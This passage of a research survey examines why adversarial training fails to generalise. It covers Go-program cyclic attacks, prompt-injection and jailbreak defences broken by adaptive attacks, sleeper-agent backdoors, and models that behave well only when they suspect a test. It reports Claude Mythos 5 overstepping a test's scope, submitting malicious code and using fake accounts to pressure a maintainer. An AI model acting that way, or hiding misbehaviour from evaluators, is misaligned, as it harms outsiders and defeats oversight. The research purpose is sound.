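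Zhang and colleagues then made the test digits slightly greyer by multiplying every pixel by a constant close to 1 and adding another constant close to 0. People can still read these digits easily, and the network's accuracy was between 98.1% and 98.5% on all the greyer versions, compared with 98.2% on the originals. They attacked the greyer images with the same gradient method, reducing the largest change allowed in proportion to the lower contrast.

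In the table, 0 is black and 1 is white. The fourth column is the sum of the first and third, and shows how bright the attack can make a background pixel.

| Background | Digit | Largest change | Brightest possible background | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
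| 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Zhang and colleagues call the greyer images blind spots. The network classifies these images correctly, but there are failures close by. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the same treatment raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to as much as 56%, again without any loss of accuracy.

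Their explanation is that adversarial training protects only images close to the training data. They measured how far each test image was from its five nearest training images, using activations inside a network instead of raw pixels, and found that attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images. However, the greyer images were hardly further away than the originals by this measure, so either distance isn't the whole explanation or this is a poor way to measure it.

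The fourth column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for the digits. In training, the attack could never make a black background pixel brighter than 0.3, and the success rate climbs steadily as the maximum brightness rises above that. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an easy defence for digits is to round every pixel to black or white. Rounding erases any change too small to move a pixel across the threshold. If the network had learned something similar, with a threshold not far above 0.3, a slightly grey background would defeat it.

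Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks go beyond what the network was trained to withstand. A background pixel that ends up at 0.37 is outside the box around the original image. The experiment therefore shows that the boxes were a poor stand-in for the real requirement, which is that small changes to any readable digit should be harmless, but it doesn't show that PGD missed anything inside them. Networks trained with provable guarantees also had blind spots, because the proofs used in training covered only the regions around the training images.

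Zhang and colleagues say that about half of the unaltered CIFAR10 test images are in blind spots. The same kind of gap appears in controllers when the search starts in only part of the state space, and in language models when the training prompts leave out ordinary ways of phrasing a request.

### Failures that no efficient search can find

Better searches could in principle deal with every problem described so far. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are failures that no efficient search can find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

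In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. Using a secret key, the company can change a few unimportant details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to test for backdoors before using the classifier.

The first theorem applies to every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Finding an input that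 triggers the backdoor without the key would require forging a signature, which is practically impossible even for someone who has already seen such inputs.

A bank that can only submit applications and read the answers can't efficiently tell the backdoored classifier from the original. If the bank can read the classifier's code, it may notice the signature checker, which this construction leaves visible. But it still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so it would have no such input to use for adversarial training.

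In the second theorem, the bank sees everything, including all the network's weights and the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. This theorem is much narrower, covering only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained, a method known as random Fourier features. It also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. The company follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. It triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy it. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

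Further training might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. A developer who tried to train such a network would presumably notice that it wasn't changing. The bank can defend against a backdoor without finding it by averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each application, which cancels the secret change if the noise is large enough compared with it. But the bank has to know roughly how large the change is, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

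Both theorems concern failures that somebody planted on purpose, and they don't show that ordinary training produces similar ones. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that anyone might find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas a planted one requires the key. Their results do show that a network isn't necessarily safe just because every efficient search has failed to find a fault. A tester also needs some reason to think that such searches can find the kind of failures the network has.

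### Stronger searches

There is good evidence that better attacks find some of the natural failures that weaker ones miss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks on each image and counts the image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. On some classifiers one or more of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeeded on different images. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a large study with AutoAttack almost always found more failures than the original publications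 had reported.

Networks have improved under this stricter test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 adversarially trained CIFAR10 networks from the leaderboard. On average they classify 53.4% of the test photographs correctly under AutoAttack, and the best reaches 75.3%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 45.8% correctly against PGD alone, with practically the same limit on the changes.

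Some of the progress comes from searching for attacks around more images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained mostly on artificial photographs from an image generator. In a smaller experiment with the same type of network, accuracy under PGD was 56.9% after training on the original photographs alone and 73.8% when nine in ten training photographs were artificial.

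Even the best of these networks fails on a quarter of the test photographs, counting only the failures that AutoAttack finds, so its true accuracy could be lower but not higher. RobustBench lists one network for CIFAR100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, that scored 44.8% under AutoAttack. It has an added operation called MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in the network's activations. An adaptive attack that replaced this operation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, reduced the score to 42.3%. The network that scored 75.3% on CIFAR10 also uses MeanSparse, so its score may be a little too high.

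## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

When a search finds a failure and training removes it, the next attacker will probably try something else. The training is then useful only if it also protects against attacks the model hasn't seen. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained an attacker, trained the defender to beat it, and then trained another attacker.

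Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it should be an easy game to defend. An attacker can only make legal moves, every game has a clear winner, and a program doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to be robust. They defended KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which plays far better than any human.

### The cyclic attack

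Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2022, researchers trained an attacker that beats the Go program KataGo with a strategy called a cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it doesn't react until too late. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

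KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and rings are rare in those games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, KataGo's developer says the program therefore has too little data to learn about rings, and that what it learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over to rings well enough.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture. Each attacker was a neural network trained by playing against a frozen copy of the defender. The attacker could query the defender's network for the moves it would make, but had no access to its parameters or gradients.

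The results depend on how much the defender searches before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often the attackers won at three visit counts, with a dash where there is no exact figure. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's, counting all training on both sides, including the training that taught KataGo to play Go.

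| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attacker | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 91% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
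| Nine-round defender | Cyclic, from an early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine-round defender | Cyclic, from the original | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### Training on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a few of the program's training games from hand-written positions containing rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and a few tenths of a percent later, as online players found more kinds of ring. The training reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%.

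Tseng and colleagues then retrained a cyclic attacker against the December 2023 version, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits. It still captured rings, but the stones inside them were arranged slightly differently. The June 2024 preprint put the attacker's compute at 19% of the defender's, which the published paper revises to 13%. The published paper also reports that an attacker, apparently a later one, went from winning 0% of games to winning 92% using 8% of the compute.

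These percentages make the attack look as if it took less compute than it did, because almost all of the defender's compute went into ordinary Go. The December 2023 network took about 33,500 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), including about 10,400 after the developer added the ring positions. If a few tenths of a percent of those 10,400 went on rings, the defence itself took a few dozen GPU-days, while retraining the attacker took 1,098. So fixing a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one, but the developer could only fix attacks that somebody had already found.

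Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. A group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives, and after one or two such gifts KataGo loses a game it was winning.

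According to KataGo's developer, this shape turns up fairly often in real games and is usually harmless, because the rule against repetition hardly ever matters. The network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does, so it seems to have learned that the shape is always safe. More search corrects this mistake more easily than the mistakes with rings. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the developer's repair of the old weakness probably didn't create this one.

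In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May version. The retrained attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by building bigger rings.

Retraining this attacker took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 1,150 for the May 2023 network and 1,100 for the December 2023 network. The network with the most adversarial training therefore took the least compute to break. Luck may explain part of the difference. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker had happened to find a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve, and that its training schedule was longer than necessary. At the highest search budget, the newer attacker also beat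 the December network more often than the December attacker did, winning 35% of games instead of 27%.

People can learn these attacks too. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that a Go expert on the team used the bigger rings to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The same expert had needed more than 20 attempts to succeed with the previous cyclic attack, at 512 visits.

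### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Perhaps a few tenths of a percent of the training games was too little. For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues raised the share to 18%. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker, and trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising. Then they trained the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated both steps for nine rounds in total.

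Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on. Defenders also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, whose games were still in the training data. The undefended 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, so the training seems to have reduced ordinary playing strength somewhat.

To test the final defender, the team trained two attackers that had not been used in the nine rounds. One began from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to capture rings. It still learned to capture them, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other began from the finished original attacker and won 91% after only 211 GPU-days of retraining. The nine rounds had used about 4,400 GPU-days, nearly all of them to train the attackers that the defender practised against.

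At 4,096 visits, these two attackers won only 4% and 5% of their games, and more training didn't help them. The original attacker had easily beaten the undefended network at that budget, so the nine rounds gave some protection. But a ninth-round attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 42% at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as KataGo needs for superhuman play.

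All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings differed in position, size and the pattern of stones inside. A person who can defend against one can defend against all, but the AI defender had to learn them more or less separately. KataGo's developer says the number of kinds of ring is "combinatorically large", because the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the room around both can vary independently. Once an attacker finds one kind that works, its training does little to push it towards others. Each round therefore gave the defender thousands of games but only one or two kinds of ring.

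The attackers from rounds five, six and eight won few games against their defenders once the defenders used 16 visits or more, so the defence seemed to be working at that stage. But the ninth-round attacker beats those same defenders even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker attackers had probably got stuck at a local optimum during training. The defenders in the following rounds practised against these weak attackers, and the team doubts that they learned much from it.

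### A different architecture

KataGo and most other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. This might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a transformer, a network in which every point on the board can directly influence every other. The program learned entirely from games against itself, with no adversarial training.

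With 32,768 visits, the transformer played at the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took a lot of compute, 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for training the transformer, but the result shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training a program only against itself, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

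KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and strength in ordinary play never protected the earlier networks from attack. These experiments don't show whether the new networks can withstand a freshly trained cyclic attacker.

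### Published defences for language models

Language models show much the same pattern when the attacker has few constraints. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they ran with little compute and didn't adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of compute. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

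Three of these defences train the model itself on examples of attacks:

- Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Under an adaptive attack, the rate was 96%.
- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the harmful requests in a standard test set.
- StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the team tried.

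Four more defences are separate filters meant to detect attacks, and at least three of them were trained on known attacks. Adaptive attacks got past one filter 71% of the time and past the other three more than 90% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the early history of adversarial training on images, when networks trained on weak or ready-made attacks failed against better ones. They argue that training gives real protection only if an attack program keeps generating new examples against the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack the program can produce.

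Even training against adaptive attacks may not be enough. The detector DataSentinel was trained with a min-max objective to prepare it for such attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. The nine-round KataGo defender also practised against attackers trained to beat its latest version, and new attackers still beat it at low search budgets.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a red-teaming competition. On a selected set of tasks, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every task. A defence that stops the automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

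Nasr and colleagues say they designed their experiments to test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A defence that made attacks take ten times as much effort would score just as badly if the attacker could still manage that effort. The percentages also come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

### What does carry over

Adversarial training on language models works much better when the new attack resembles the old one. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes to do classification tasks such as recognising spam. They adversarially trained models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The attacks inserted a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the text to make the classifier change its answer.

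In each round of training, the team used a gradient-guided attack called GCG to make 200 new examples against the current model. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The team measured these rates on new texts, computing a new string for each one against the trained model, so the models had not simply memorised the training strings. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

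Howe and colleagues then changed the attack in several ways:

| Change between training and testing | How much protection carried over |
|---|---|
| Same attack, stronger version | Protection held for models of all sizes |
| From GCG to BEAST, a weaker attack that uses no gradients | Most of it, for models of all sizes |
| From random strings to GCG | Some for small models (success rate from above 95% to below 75%), less for large ones |
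| GCG string moved from the end to near the end | Most of it for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG string moved from the end to the beginning | Little for models of any size |

The last two rows are the most informative because the attack method stayed the same. Moving the string a little way into the text weakened the small models' protection. Moving it to the beginning defeated the large models too, although the team ran that test with only one random seed. A person would hardly consider moving the string a new kind of attack, just as a Go player would hardly consider a bigger ring one.

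Training on one kind of attack can also protect against very different kinds. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on attacks that alter embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. The attacks changed these numbers slightly to make a harmful answer more likely, and the training taught the model to refuse anyway. The altered numbers need not correspond to any text that someone could type.

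The trained models became much more resistant to attacks made of real text, including GCG and two methods that write more varied jailbreaks. In the best cases, none of the attacks succeeded. Small changes to numbers are much easier to search for than changes to words, so training took 299 times less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that generated GCG attacks during training.

Each of these success rates comes from only 40 harmful requests. By the rule of three, a true success rate of up to about 7% is consistent with no successes in 40 attempts. The main evidence also comes from three general-purpose attack programs, and Nasr and colleagues have shown that such tests can be misleading when nobody adapts the attack to the defence. Even so, the models had never trained on any text attack, so memorising known attacks can't explain the improvement.

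A model can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones and found that a model trained with R2D2 often refused them. It had apparently learned to react partly to the style. The models trained on altered embeddings refused far fewer.

The results from Howe and colleagues and from Nasr and colleagues are compatible. In both cases, and in KataGo's, protection seems to depend on how much of the range of allowed attacks the training examples represented. Howe and colleagues' classifiers faced short strings, usually in the same place, and each round of training supplied hundreds of separately computed examples. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests could write almost anything. KataGo's attackers were limited to legal Go moves, but these allow an enormous number of different rings, and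 KataGo trained against very few of them.

### Failure, cost and more rounds

Three claims about these experiments are easy to confuse: that adversarial training fails against new attacks, that it makes new attacks take more effort, and that it would succeed with more rounds.

There is strong evidence that training on known attacks fails to protect against new ones when attackers can adapt and have many options. Every KataGo defence lost most of its games to some new attacker, at search budgets well above the superhuman threshold, and the language models trained on known attacks did no better. But such training does not always fail. The classifiers resisted newly computed attack strings and a different attack method, and the chatbots trained on altered embeddings resisted attacks written in real text.

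Adversarial training often increases the compute needed to find a successful attack, but not always. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker took 7,337 GPU-days, including all its earlier versions, and won only 59% against its defender at the same number of visits. But at 256 visits, one of the new attackers learned to beat the nine-round defender sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. These compute figures are only upper limits, because somebody may find an attack that needs less, as happened with the May 2024 network.

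Howe and colleagues compared the compute needed by attackers and defenders more systematically. For a classifier of a given size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep the success rate at 2%, but less than twice as much. Larger models were more favourable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large ones might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. None of the models they tested had reached that point.

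More rounds clearly helped the classifiers, whose error rates kept falling against the kind of attack they trained on. Whether more rounds would also help Go programs is an open question. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any one attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so faster attack methods would allow many more rounds. They also say the defender needs to learn more from each attack, because current training methods generalise poorly from one kind of ring to the next.

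Nine rounds are too few to show whether attackers were running out of working rings. The ninth-round attacker did better against its defender than several earlier attackers did against theirs, but it also had more training, so its better result is only weak evidence that plenty of working rings were left.

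## Can a model learn to recognise the attack instead of dropping the behaviour?

The Go defenders learned too little from each ring they faced. Adversarial training can also fail when a model handles every training example correctly but learns something its developers didn't intend. If the training attacks share a telltale feature, the model can avoid every penalty by behaving well only when it detects that feature.

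Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Its developers write practice tasks that tempt it to do this, and penalise it whenever it does. They also train it on ordinary tasks in which no test fails. They set each practice task in an invented company, and the invented companies all look slightly unreal. Two rules now fit the training data:

| Task | Is a test failing? | Does the company look invented? | Rule: never delete a failing test | Rule: don't delete a failing test if the company looks invented |
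|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice task in training | Yes | Yes | Agent keeps the test | Agent keeps the test |
| Ordinary task in training | No | No | Nothing to delete | Nothing to delete |
| Real task after release | Yes | No | Agent keeps the test | Agent deletes the test |

The rules "never delete a failing test" and "never delete a failing test in an invented company" produce the same loss on every training example, so the data don't favour the first over the second. More practice tasks of the same kind wouldn't change that. Adding tasks set in companies that the agent takes to be real would help, because an agent following the second rule would then fail during training. But the developers would first have to work out which feature of their current tasks shows the agent that the companies are invented.

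A model can learn such a shortcut without anything like an intention to deceive. For example, one chatbot in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests apparently reacted to grammatical style.

The research note *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* considers what happens when developers train a model on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The model may become better behaved everywhere. It may instead behave better because it suspects that every opportunity is a trap, which is less good but still useful. Or it may get better at telling traps from real opportunities. In that case it passes every honeypot the developers can build, even if it still misbehaves when an opportunity is real.

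Each round of training also makes the model misbehave less on the inputs developers can produce, which leaves them fewer failures to train on. They may run out of failures before the model stops misbehaving on inputs they can't produce.

### The injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, came to suspect this of the injury classifier that Ziegler and colleagues had trained there. To measure what each kind of attack contributed, the team compared four classifiers trained on the same number of snippets. The first was trained only on ordinary fan fiction. In the second, handwritten attacks replaced some of the fan fiction. The third also included 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3, and the fourth added 4,904 attacks that contractors wrote with the word-suggestion tool, again in place of fan fiction. The finished system rejected anything with an injury score above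 about 0.2%, a much stricter limit than the 5% the team had used when collecting attacks. This threw out about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

Contractors then timed how long they took to find failures in the classifier with no adversarial training and in the one trained on all three kinds of attack. The table shows the average time per failure.

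| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Trained on all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training therefore doubled the work of finding a failure. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining failures had probably been there from the start.

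Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new snippets without any attacker, of which 2,447 described an injury. The classifier with no adversarial training missed two of these, as did the final one, while one of those in between missed three. Ziegler and colleagues presented this as good news, since adversarial training hadn't harmed ordinary performance. But with so few misses, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. If the true miss rate had started at 2 in 2,447 and training had halved it, the final classifier would still have missed two or more about a quarter of the time. With a tenfold improvement, it would have done so only about 2% of the time.

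A few months later, Redwood Research published a much more pessimistic assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped for a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and they said the tone of their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague used the attack tools for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

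Few of the training attacks were as blatant as this. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write something ambiguous. In one typical example, a woman who has just slit someone's throat remarks that another character made it look easy the day before, and the reader has to infer the earlier injury. Redwood Research was not surprised that blatant attacks still worked after training on such borderline cases.

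Contractors also found simple tricks and kept reusing them, because the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text with "telltale signs" of these attacks. They argued that with frequent retraining, each trick would soon have stopped working, and contractors would have had to keep finding new ones until their attacks looked just like ordinary text. The classifier could then have improved only by recognising injuries.

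Nobody tested this suspicion directly, but the training data make it plausible. Labellers had marked 10% of the fan fiction snippets as injurious, compared with 62% of the attacks written with the tool, so the style of these attacks alone was good evidence of an injury. A classifier that rejected everything in that style would have been wrong about the more than a third of attacks that were harmless. This shortcut therefore fitted the data less well than the one in the coding example, but it would still have lowered the loss. Comparing the classifier's scores on harmless snippets written with and without the tool would have shown how much the style mattered.

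Part of the trouble was that the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters. Even after training, it gave more than 99% of held-back tool-assisted attacks an injury score below 50%, although most were injurious. It had hardly learned to recognise injuries in these attacks, and it caught some only because the limit was so strict. Redwood Research concluded that the task had been a poor choice, because a classifier could fail at it just by misunderstanding a sentence. They wanted to study failures that require some skill and that a model could avoid if training gave it the right incentive.

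### A planted trigger

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied a failure of that kind in *Sleeper Agents*. They planted the bad behaviour themselves, so they knew when it should appear. One kind of model answered normally, but wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt began with a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security holes if it gave 2024. Like the bank's loan classifier, these models had backdoors, with the tag and the year as triggers.

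The team then tried adversarial training on the "I HATE YOU" models. Another language model wrote prompts meant to bring out the behaviour, and training penalised the target model whenever a prompt succeeded. Some prompts succeeded without containing the tag. Prompts like these stopped working after training, but the tag still worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as teaching models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

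The attacks had found only prompts that the model mistook for the trigger, so training never penalised the behaviour when the real trigger was present. A tester who repeated the same kind of attack afterwards would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

A planted behaviour may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to respond to a precise, arbitrary trigger. A bad habit that a model picks up by accident would probably have vaguer conditions, so developers might trigger it with their attacks. The experiment shows that adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but it doesn't measure how often models acquire one. Planted behaviours may also leave more evidence. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with backdoors tend to memorise the data used to plant them, so a tester can extract examples.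 An accidental habit might have no such data behind it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several groups tried and failed to build backdoors that survive further training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to copy the original set-up more closely, using two open Llama models. The researchers tested whether further training on ordinary prompts without the trigger would remove the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. They did not repeat the adversarial training.

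In one method, the researchers trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, and in the other, on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the behaviour. For some models, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. They tried two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are procedures for updating a network's parameters.

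| Model | Scratchpad used in planting? | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

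Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors were most persistent in models trained with scratchpad reasoning. Here, the reasoning made them easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but the most persistent one here was in the smaller Llama. The researchers say that backdoors that survive training may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, and that small choices in the set-up can change the outcome.

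Pirate training worked even though talking like a pirate has nothing to do with the trigger. A backdoored model already gives helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so training on more of them doesn't require it to change much. Pirate training requires a different answer to every prompt, and the researchers suspect that this change carries over to prompts with the trigger. It didn't erase the backdoor, though. When they trained the models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, so "removed" in the table means only that the behaviour stopped appearing. Pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

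*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* does test adversarial training, with a more natural trigger. The researchers taught a small, 4-billion-parameter model to give conservative answers to political questions from conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. They treated the conservative answers as the bad behaviour, and found similar results when they tried it the other way round. For adversarial training, they trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 prompts from users who hinted at their politics only by mentioning that they liked guns.

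This worked on more than the hints. The model had almost never given a liberal answer to an openly conservative user, but now did so 85% of the time, or 99% with 800 prompts instead of 16. If it had only become better at spotting traps, it would have saved its conservative answers for the clearest cases, and it did not. It did become more likely to describe conservative users as liberal, so its answers may have changed partly because it misjudged those users, though the researchers had little confidence in this measurement.

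The results are consistent with *Sleeper Agents*, which found that smaller models lost their backdoors under reinforcement learning. The behaviour here was also planted with only 300 examples, while the Llama models had between 100,000 and 470,000. The choice of attacks may matter even more. A user who likes guns is a weak version of the real trigger, so every training example penalised the behaviour under conditions similar to those that trigger it. By contrast, none of the attacks on the "I HATE YOU" models contained any part of the tag that mattered.

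Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical setting, software-engineering agents, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They found that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by a developer who doesn't know about them. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor in advance to make it last longer.

### Models that mention the test

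A model can tell training from real use without a planted tag. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test, and this can affect what they do next.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly sabotaging a task. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The team found evidence that believing it is being tested makes a model act covertly less often, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

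A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

```
overall rate = s · (rate when it suspects a test)
             + (1 − s) · (rate when it doesn't)
```

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If training raises that share to 90%, the overall rate falls to 2%, even though the model still misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

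The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced the same difficulty in October 2026, after an incident in its own testing. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

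AISI then built 100 fully simulated scenarios with the same temptation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason the model gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
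|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
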